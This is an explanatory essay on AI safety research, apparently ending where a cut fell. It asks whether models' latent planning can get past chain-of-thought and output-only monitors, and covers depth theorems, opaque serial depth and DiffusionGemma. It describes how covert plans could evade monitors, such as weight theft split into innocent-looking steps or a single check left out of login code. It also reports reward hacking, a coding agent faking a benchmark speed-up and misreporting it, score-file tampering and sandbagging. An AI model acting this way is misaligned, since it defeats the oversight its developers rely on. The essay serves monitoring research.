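# Whether latent planning undermines chain-of-thought and output-only monitoring

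## What monitors read and what a model computes without writing

Many current language models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. A CoT monitor, usually a second language model, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. An output-only monitor looks for the same signs using only the answers and actions, such as the code a model writes and the commands it runs. Both methods depend on text, but a language model also does a great deal of computation that never becomes text. If a model can work out a harmful plan within that computation, a monitor may read all of its written reasoning and find nothing wrong.

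Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that the most dangerous tasks take so much reasoning that a model has to write some of it down. Others point to evidence that models can do more and more without writing. The answer depends on how a model produces text.

### From token to token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one more. The surrounding software adds the new token and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

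Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a vector. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and after the last layer a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token. The intermediate numbers that the model computes but does not write out are called activations or hidden states. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in one new token.

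*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component in a model's layers. Some process information within a single token position, and others, the attention components, carry it between positions. Attention lets a later position use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down. If a model computes a useful result near the top of the stack, the lower layers can't use it, at that position or any later one, unless the model writes it as a token. The token then enters at the bottom like any other input, and every layer can process it.

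*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and safety institutes, describes the chain of thought as working memory, where a model stores intermediate results for further reasoning. A model can also carry some information forward without writing it, because activations at earlier positions remain available to the higher layers at later positions. But a standard transformer cannot send that unwritten information through the full stack of layers a second time.

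### One sum, worked twice

The natural way to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 takes three steps, which give 21, then 42, then 49. Each step after the first uses the previous result.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this sum to Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 49 at once. They examined its activations with the Jacobian lens, a technique that turns an activation into a ranked list of the tokens it makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many contexts. They read this list at the final token of the prompt, layer by layer. With layers numbered from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top, none of the three results appeared in roughly the first third. All three then rose in the ranking together. From around layer 71, they reached the top of the list in the order the sum requires,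 starting with 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers altered the activations to check whether such a list was only a by-product of a calculation happening elsewhere. The layers that affected the answer were the same ones they had identified with the lens. So the model held 21 and 42 only in its activations, at a single token position, and the transcript contains just the arithmetic problem and its answer.

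Now let a model write its working: 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. To write 21 it needs only one addition. The number then stands in the text, and the next forward passes start from it as they would from a number the user had typed. The same goes for 42. Each intermediate result now sits where a monitor can read it. The model still adds 4 and 17 in its activations, though, so written steps don't abolish hidden computation. They cut it into shorter stretches. (The longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text has a name, opaque serial depth.)

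Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, usually relied on the numbers it wrote down while doing long multiplication. The model was almost always right when trained to write out its steps, but when trained to answer directly it struggled from three-digit by three-digit problems onwards and failed completely on larger ones. They then changed single values in the written steps. When they replaced a carried 2 with a 4 in 8493 × 7, the model used the altered carry and wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. There were exceptions, most often in easy sub-steps. When multiplying by 1, for example, the model copied the other number and ignored the altered carry.

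In the same experiments, the model needed somewhere to store its intermediate results, but they did not have to be readable. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to read such working. When Zhu and his co-authors removed every word and left only numbers and symbols, accuracy held up. They also added components that let the model store each intermediate number as one vector instead of a string of digits, and accuracy on multiplication hardly changed.

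"Memory" also suggests something that lasts, which can mislead when applied to agents, models that take many actions in a row. Some systems delete an agent's earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests the effect of this with a small file-handling task. A background process keeps locking or unlocking files and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent has to work out the current state before it can move files safely. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning before each command, the rate fell to about 2 percent, even though the software deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping the old reasoning added almost nothing in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes it cut the rate from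 4.6 to 1.7 percent.

In this task, then, the reasoning has most of its effect on the action that immediately follows it. The content of the reasoning also affects the action. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a history that differed in the state of one lock, the agent acted on the inserted text and against its own history. These results are encouraging for monitoring each turn as it is produced, although they come from two fairly small models and a toy file system.

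### What each monitor sees

An invented example shows how the two monitors differ. A company asks a coding agent to speed up a function that imports customer records, and supplies a benchmark that times the function on a sample file. The agent reads the benchmark script and writes in its chain of thought that the benchmark always loads the same file, that a real speed-up would take a long rewrite, and that storing the finished result for this one file would be enough to pass. It then adds a few lines of code, labeled "cache", that look up the file in a table of stored results. It runs the benchmark and reports that imports are now forty times faster.

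The output-only monitor has the code change, the benchmark run and the final message, so it has to infer the purpose of the change from the code. Because caches are so common in programming, a less careful monitor would let the change through. A careful one might notice that the table already contains one entry, for the sample file, and investigate.

The CoT monitor can read the purpose in plain words before the code exists. Korbak and colleagues say a developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review. They also explain that a model might write down something so incriminating because the basic form of reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards good final results without grading the chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answers. Models have written phrases such as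 "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Suppose instead that the agent writes only that repeated imports might benefit from a cache, then makes the same change to the code. The model may have settled on the cheat in its activations, or it may have produced a bad cache without representing cheating at all. The CoT monitor can't tell which happened because the written reasoning adds no information, so it has to judge the code much as the output-only monitor does. The output-only monitor does no worse than before, since it never had access to the reasoning.

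Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similar real case, from an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file. As the model typed the false figures, the Jacobian lens returned the word "manipulation". An output-only monitor would have had a fair chance of catching this, because overwriting a score is suspicious whatever the reasoning looks like. The invented cache example is harder to catch because the action has a possible innocent explanation.

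*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) writes X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the final answer or action, and Y for the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. It defines an output monitor, a CoT monitor and a monitor that has only X. It includes the prompt-only monitor because some prompts make cheating so likely that a monitor could score well by guessing from the prompt alone. To measure how much the reasoning adds, the framework therefore compares the accuracy of the best possible CoT monitor with that of the best possible prompt-only monitor. From here on, monitorability means how well a monitor can predict the behaviour of interest from whatever it is allowed to read.

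### Latent reasoning, latent planning and unfaithful reasoning

Discussions of hidden computation often conflate several things that require different evidence. One of these is latent reasoning, in which a model performs multi-step computation in its activations without writing any intermediate steps. Claude's immediate answer of 49 is a harmless example.

Latent planning is a kind of latent reasoning in which an internal representation of a later output shapes what the model writes before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define it by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later, and the same representation must cause the model to write a context that leads up to it. Their simplest test is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "an accountant",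 so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", both conditions hold.

When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" anyway, so the first condition holds and the second probably fails. Hanna and Ameisen also argue that finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future output but needs no plan. In the coding episode, latent planning would mean that the agent already represented the cheat when it wrote its bland sentence about caches, and that this representation led it to write that sentence. Choosing "an" over "a" is a much simpler case.

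Reasoning is unfaithful, by contrast, when the written explanation omits what drove the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a harmless case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the approximate sum and one for its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating what people write, but learned to do them separately.

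These can occur separately or together. The immediate answer of 49 came with no explanation that could be unfaithful. The account of 36 + 59 was unfaithful, but the addition involved no planning. Both occurred in another of Anthropic's examples, where a user asked for the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion, writing intermediate steps that would lead to it and presenting it as the result of a calculation.

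Oversight does not require a chain of thought to be faithful in every detail. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* treats monitorability as a separate property. When a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning has to appear in a form the monitor can read. A chain of thought could misdescribe its arithmetic throughout and still pass this test, as long as it mentioned the plan to fool the benchmark. If it left out the code's purpose, it could fail even though it described each step of the code accurately.

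The benchmark cheat is a short plan, so a model could plausibly settle on it without writing it down. Secretly copying its own weights out of a company's network would take many more steps, each depending on how the last one went. A model writes out its reasoning on some tasks because it can't do them otherwise (necessity), and on others only because it tends to (propensity). Training or an incentive to hide its reasoning could remove that tendency. If a model planned silently, a CoT monitor would lose its early evidence of intent and have only the actions to judge. An output-only monitor would still miss harm made up of actions that each look ordinary. The question is which harmful tasks a model could plan without writing the plan, and what each monitor would miss.

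## The argument that dangerous tasks must be reasoned out in text

Korbak and colleagues defend CoT monitoring with an argument about difficulty. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. The most severe harms need a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.
2. A transformer cannot work through a chain that long in its activations, so at some point it has to write intermediate results down.
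3. What it writes is, by default, language that people can read.

If all three hold, a monitor that reads the chain of thought will see some of the reasoning behind any severe harm, possibly before the model acts.

An earlier forum post, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, made much the same argument. It proposed that no language model could find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and that models would solve complex tasks by writing English text. Its third hypothesis was that the first AGIs (AI systems with roughly human-level general ability) would have language models at their core. The post put the chance of all three hypotheses being true at about 20 percent if AGI arrived before 2030.

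The case for the premise about severe harms is that causing them takes planning and avoiding detection. A model would have to do both to copy its own weights out of a company's network or to sabotage research unnoticed. In mid-2025 Korbak and colleagues thought it unlikely that any current system could steal its own weights without someone noticing, even with no safeguards in place. That judgement was soon out of date. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model might be able to do everything its risk scenarios required, given enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The premise can still hold for models this capable, as long as they do such things by reasoning at length.

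The need to reason in text follows from the one-way flow of information through a transformer's layers. Theorems on transformer depth formalize this, and *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports experiments in which current models struggle to plan many steps ahead in their activations alone.

Readability has weaker support, because nothing in the architecture forces a token to mean what it means in English. Korbak and colleagues rely on the tendency of models trained on human text to keep using words as people do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how this tendency could fail. A model could drift into language that outsiders can't follow, hide a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, or reason with concepts that no person has. According to Schulz, nobody had yet shown models doing this to a significant degree without being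 instructed or trained to, although OpenAI's o3 already used some words in ways that were hard to interpret. Anthropic later tested Mythos Preview by replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so on those problems it was relying on the ordinary meaning of the text and not on a code in the exact wording.

Korbak and colleagues combine the claims about writing and readability into what they call the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it. Not all of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so a model could write only harmless-looking steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations. The property may also fail for future models, especially if new architectures pass hidden states back through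 the layers without writing a token. It covers only difficult tasks, and dangerous tasks are not necessarily difficult. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning, but they call the general question open.

### Having to write and tending to write

A monitor benefits equally from reasoning a model has to write out (necessity) and reasoning it merely tends to write out (propensity). The difference matters once developers penalise long chains of thought during training, or the model learns that someone is reading them. The model can then drop any step it didn't need to write and perform just as well. Dropping a step it did need would make it fail the task, so it could hide that step only by disguising it, which Korbak and colleagues expect more advanced models may learn to do.

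Whether a model must write out its plans also affects what a monitor can conclude from finding nothing. If a model can't carry out a theft without writing down the plan, a readable chain of thought with no plan in it is good evidence that no theft is under way. It is only weak evidence if the model merely tends to write its plans down, because the plan may be in the activations. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety in such cases, where monitoring can still catch misbehaviour but can't rule it out.

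They also say it is unclear how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from models needing to reason in text, and how much from their tendency to do so. Some of the hacks that models have announced in plain words were probably simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. If so, they are little evidence of whether a model with a reason to hide its plans would reveal them.

### The shrinking set

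The main worry about this argument is that, even if it is correct, it can come to apply to fewer tasks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that fewer tasks will have the externalized reasoning property as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

Let d(T) be the smallest number of dependent steps needed for a dangerous task T, and let c be the largest number of steps a model can chain together without writing. The model must write only when d(T) is greater than c. As c increases, the number of tasks on a fixed list that meet this condition can fall but not rise.

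Here are three invented tasks for an agent at a software company, with invented step counts. Approving a payment to an account it recognises as fraudulent takes two steps. Planting a flaw in the login system that reviewers will mistake for an oversight takes ten. Copying its own weights to an outside server over several days, without setting off an alarm, takes sixty. A model that can manage only one step without writing (c = 1) has to write something down for all three. At c = 4 it can approve the payment silently, and at c = 15 it can also plan the login flaw silently. Even at c = 15 it has to write something down to steal the weights, because that takes four times as many steps as it can manage without writing.

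Whether monitoring still works depends on what it is for. If the only concern is stolen weights, a wide margin remains at c = 15. But coverage of every dangerous task is no longer assured once c reaches 2, because the model can then do the easiest one.

The step counts aren't fixed either. A model that has seen thousands of examples of a certain security flaw may recall it in one step where another model would need ten to work it out, so d can fall while c rises. A new architecture could also raise c suddenly. The argument doesn't establish how large c is today or how fast it is growing, so both have to be measured.

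### Harms that need little reasoning

The fraudulent payment was already a problem for the argument before c rose. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions need no reasoning, and they expect this to matter more as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. The damage a short decision can do depends mostly on what the model can access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely review what they do, but highly plausible if models routinely do such work with very little oversight. It also includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which involve no plan for a monitor to find.

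Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is a harder case. A model that helps with safety research could do slightly worse work than it is capable of, and Anthropic says that subtle sandbagging may not require much step-by-step reasoning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4. It argued that the model could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models improve. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and asked for deeper investigation of obfuscated misaligned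 reasoning.

Defenders of the argument can reply by limiting it to harms that do need planning, which is sound but narrows the argument a good deal. Schulz takes this approach, holding that if a model could cause a catastrophe without any reasoning a monitor could read, developers have to rule that out by some other means. For the fraudulent payment, a company can use a familiar safeguard and require a second approval above a certain amount. Such safeguards help less against sandbagging, where the damage comes from many small shortfalls, none of which would need approval on its own.

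### Written reasoning that leaves out the harmful part

A hard coding problem may take pages of reasoning while the cheat at the end takes a moment. In that case the model had to write, yet it didn't have to write about the cheat. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a simple division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning misses this. They replace it with four levels, each stricter than the last:

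- Level 0: the model may not need written reasoning at all, as when it cheats on an easy task by hard-coding the expected test results.
- Level 1: it needs written reasoning to reach its answer, but perhaps not for the part the monitor cares about. It might reason at length, find that it can't solve the problem, and then hard-code the results without further thought.
- Level 2: it can't handle the part the monitor cares about separately from the written reasoning. That part may still be no more than a slight bias running through steps that are mainly about something else.
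- Level 3.m: that part needs at least m forward passes in a row devoted mainly to it, as an elaborate cheat would.

They then looked for monitoring failures at the lower levels, using harmless tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary when the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1 percent if forced to answer immediately. To test whether a detail in the record mattered, they deleted it and compared how often the model was right with and without it. If the model is right at rate p with the detail and at a lower rate q without it, then at least (p − q)/p of the correct answers depended on the detail. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never gave either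 as a reason in its chain of thought.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether a detail in the patient's record, such as sex, influenced the answer only after the model had written its reasoning. They took reasoning the model had written without the detail, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and only then added the detail to the record. This reproduced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and about 14 percent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning even though the text didn't mention it, which is more troubling for monitoring than an influence added only at the end would be.

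The visible reasoning tilted the models towards one diagnosis, but a monitor reading it would have seen no sign of this. The models were small, though, with at most 31 billion parameters, and such a tilt is much simpler than a plan.

The reply is that a real plan would be harder to leave out of the reasoning text. Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that the chain of thought becomes monitorable again at level 3.m once m is large enough, provided that training hasn't put pressure on the reasoning, that the model can't control it well, and that it stays legible. Anthropic's similar argument about Mythos Preview is that if a topic is missing from the reasoning text, the text is probably not helping the model reason about it, so the model has to deal with it inside its forward passes, where it can do less. The thyroid result shows that text can carry the influence of something it never names, but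 the experiment did not show text carrying a multi-step plan this way.

The premise about severe harms should therefore say that the harmful part of a task has to be long, however long the whole task is. This changes the invented step counts. The login flaw takes ten steps if the model has to devise something that will fool a reviewer, but the harmful part takes only one if the model can leave out a check while writing several hundred lines of harmless code.

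### Long tasks cut into short decisions

Stealing the weights seemed to require written reasoning because it takes sixty steps, but an agent doesn't have to work through them all at once. It can run a command to see which servers it can reach, save the list to a file, and use the list an hour later to choose where to send data. Each decision may need only two or three steps of unwritten reasoning. The files and command results hold the intermediate results that, according to the argument, would have to appear in the chain of thought.

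Strictly speaking, the premise about transformers still holds, and opaque serial depth stays low, because those intermediate results have passed through text. But a reader can't tell from a list of servers why the agent wanted it. The model might never write down its purpose if it works that purpose out again internally at each decision.

Some plans are hard to divide into separate silent decisions, because the right choice at the start depends on what the agent will need much later, and working that out takes a long chain of reasoning. Errors also add up. If an agent gets each silent decision right 95 percent of the time, and the decisions are independent, it gets forty in a row right only about 13 percent of the time. Mouseli and Moayedi's locked-file results suggest that small models, at least, make many such errors when they can't reason in writing. But at 99 percent per decision, the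 chance of forty correct decisions rises to about 67 percent, so the protection these errors provide weakens quickly as models become more reliable.

The practical reply is to let the monitor read the files and command results together with the chain of thought and judge the whole sequence of actions. That may well work, but the monitor then has to infer the purpose from the actions, and the argument no longer guarantees that the purpose will be written down.

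### Showing what a model cannot do silently

All of these replies depend on knowing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Schulz proposes requiring developers to show this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would first show that the model can't cause the catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning in the chain of thought that would make it possible. For theft of the weights, that means testing whether the model can carry out the theft with no written reasoning, and separately whether it can plan the theft in writing without the monitor noticing.

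Both parts of the argument are hard to test. If developers block only the section marked as reasoning, the model can reason in its answer instead, and the test overstates its ability to reason silently. If they leave it no room for extra tokens, the test may understate that ability, because models can do some useful parallel computation while processing meaningless filler tokens. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview benefited from filler tokens to a limited extent. To test the monitoring part, Schulz would give the model every aid a prompt can supply, including explanations of the monitor and strategies for evading it, since a widely deployed model will probably encounter published descriptions of such strategies anyway.

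Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, could undermine tests of what a model can do without written reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same objection to a related safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. Because a model might sandbag, its scores show only the least it can do, while a safety case needs to establish the most it can do. To sandbag on a test without written reasoning, a model would have to recognise the test and give a wrong answer, which is a short, silent decision that the necessity argument doesn't cover.

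In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic generally no longer relied on the model being unable to do the dangerous tasks, and relied instead on limits to what it could do covertly and reliably. Its evidence was that written reasoning helped the model on code and mathematics, and that the model could solve much longer mathematics problems with it than without. It concluded that the model should be significantly less capable of covert work than of open work on tasks that benefit from sequential reasoning. The first part of Schulz's safety case calls for a broad assessment of which tasks in the risk scenarios the model could do without extended reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have one.

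### What follows for output-only monitoring

Even if all its premises are true, this argument gives no assurance about output-only monitoring, because an output-only monitor does not read the chain of thought. For the same reason, such a monitor loses no chain-of-thought evidence if models become able to reason more without writing it out.

Latent planning may slightly weaken output-only monitoring in an indirect way. Models sometimes write out their reasoning in the answer itself, where an output-only monitor can read it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its private reasoning in messages to users. A model that needs less written reasoning will probably include less of it in its answers.

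The argument also does not show that reading outputs is an adequate fallback. Korbak and colleagues favour CoT monitoring partly because it could catch misbehaviour that is harder to catch from actions alone, so a developer who has to rely on outputs may catch less. They recommend several layers of monitoring and hope that the layers will fail in different cases. That may well happen in a long data theft, because a model that keeps its plan out of the chain of thought still has to move the data, which an output monitor could catch. But a brief harmful act that looks like ordinary work, such as leaving one check out of a login system, could get past both monitors.

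## Theory: how many steps an architecture allows between written words

The claim that a model must write down long reasoning is based on the one-way flow of information through its layers. Developers fix the number of layers before training, and each layer processes every token position at once. A forward pass can therefore do many computations in parallel, but only a short series of steps that each depend on the last.

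If a 60-layer model answers a prompt immediately, its longest chain of dependent computation is 60 layers. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the chain can run through the stack about 1,000 times, or about 60,000 layers.

The activations at those 1,000 positions don't deepen the hidden computation, because only higher layers can use them. A path that avoids the written tokens can pass through at most 60 layers, however many positions it crosses, so filler tokens can't lengthen it. A longer chain has to pass through a written token at least once every 60 layers, and a monitor that reads all 1,000 tokens sees each of those points.

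### What the theorems prove

Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the calculation takes when gates run in parallel as much as possible.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and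 colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers whose precision stays constant, as it does in practice. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class for the same circuits without MAJORITY gates.

The limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any architecture with this advantage will probably face similar restrictions.

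Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, gives a list of n instructions that each rearrange them, and asks for the final order. Theorists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't solve this for every n. If so, a transformer that answers immediately must fail when the list gets long enough. A transformer that writes down the current order after each instruction only has to work out one rearrangement at a time.

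Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much each amount of writing adds. In words, a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out t steps of an ordinary program, and there are limits on how much more it can do. Formally, let f be the function that takes a text and returns the next token. Running the model repeatedly gives f⁰(x) = x and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot adds the new token to the end of the text. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer answers correctly after writing t(n) tokens, for every input of every length n. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given number of steps or amount of memory. Then

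TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

and CoT(t(n)) also lies within TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors. To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine and looks back over those tokens to recover what the machine has in memory.

The benefit depends on how t grows with the input. If it grows like log n, the model gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few tokens would help. With a number of tokens proportional to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, so it can track the cups. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. These constructions use an idealized form of attention and slightly modified layers. They show what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, but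 training may not produce those weights.

Li and colleagues prove a related result, that a transformer with T written tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, one of the four, has a parallel solution and needs very few layers. On the other three, which included rearrangements like those of the cups, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while those that wrote out steps succeeded with a few layers.

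These results apply to a model of fixed depth and an input that grows without limit, so they imply less about a given task of moderate length. For the cups, a model could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 rearrangements. A 60-layer model may well have room for ten rounds in one forward pass. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, another of the four tasks. How soon a model runs out of layers when it plans without writing anything down depends on which kind of problem planning resembles.

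Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give some evidence that planning is the harder kind in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve this planning problem in general. They take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. But solving the problem in general includes solving the hardest cases, and an easy or familiar plan could take far fewer steps.

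### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a number that developers could calculate for a particular model. They chose circuit depth because it depends only on the function that a network computes. A layer count depends on how layers are defined, and it is unclear whether a normalization operation is a layer of its own or whether an attention layer counts for more than a linear one.

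They treat a model's whole run as one large circuit, with each output token wired back in as an input. Every gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. They then mark the nodes that a person could read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. For each readable node u, let f_u be the function that computes it from earlier readable nodes. Its depth is

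Depth(f_u) = min over circuits C that compute f_u of (the length of the longest path in C),

and the opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable nodes. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that condition, an exponentially large lookup table could stand in for a long computation and make it appear shallow.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network is one such circuit. The method searches backwards from each readable node, adding up the depth of each operation and stopping at the next readable node. Each gate takes at most two inputs, so n numbers must be added in pairs, and their sum has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

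Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple function (1), which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), which takes 4 steps. The output neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the results in pairs (2), which takes 3 steps. The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

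The same bookkeeping works for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers. Looking up an input token costs 19. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers costs 169. The other four attend to the whole text of T tokens and cost 151 + 2 log₂ T each. A final normalization adds 17, and scoring the possible next tokens adds 12. The total is

19 + 22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 17 + 12 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

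or 4,490 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8.

The figure of 4,490 steps is useful for comparing designs, but it is not a count of thoughts. One layer takes about 170 steps, many of them spent adding up long lists of numbers. For example, summing 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds. Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, takes 11,662 steps, or about 188 per layer.

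Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound on depth. On the Gemma 3 models, its results are about 28 percent higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth, but this model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48, which must account for much of the difference.

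### One model with two very different depths

The choice of which nodes count as readable can change the result enormously, as it does for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on its current guess at each token and, for each position, an average of the vectors for the possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model finds them.

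Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways. The matching Gemma 4 model, which has the same underlying architecture but writes one token at a time, has a bound of 21,235. If the intermediate states of DiffusionGemma are unreadable, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times as high. If they are readable, the path covers a single revision and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times as high. (Forty-eight revisions is the maximum. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so the high figure would normally be about a third as large.)

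The ratios are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the program counts a sorting operation that adds nothing to the real serial depth. These mixture-of-experts models sort tokens into groups for efficiency and later reverse the sorting. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that is not a mixture of experts, has a bound of only 13,750.

To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. At each position they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85 percent of the tokens they kept matched the final token at that position or one nearby, or were close to one of these in meaning, even in the first revisions. The vectors mostly carried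 guesses about the finished text, which is good evidence for the lower figure.

Keeping the top eight tokens at each position also preserved performance, but many of those tokens had no clear relation to the final text, especially in later revisions. These tokens may be noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The result also depends on how Google trained this model, and the researchers warn that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

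Readable intermediate states also help only if the monitor reads them. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text omitted a digit that the reasoning needed. A CoT monitor would have to read the revisions as well to see the 3, and an output-only monitor would see only "Gold". On existing monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma 4 from the finished text alone. However, its reasoning in those tests ran over many blocks, and between blocks it works like an ordinary model.

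### Redwood's rules for a readable bottleneck

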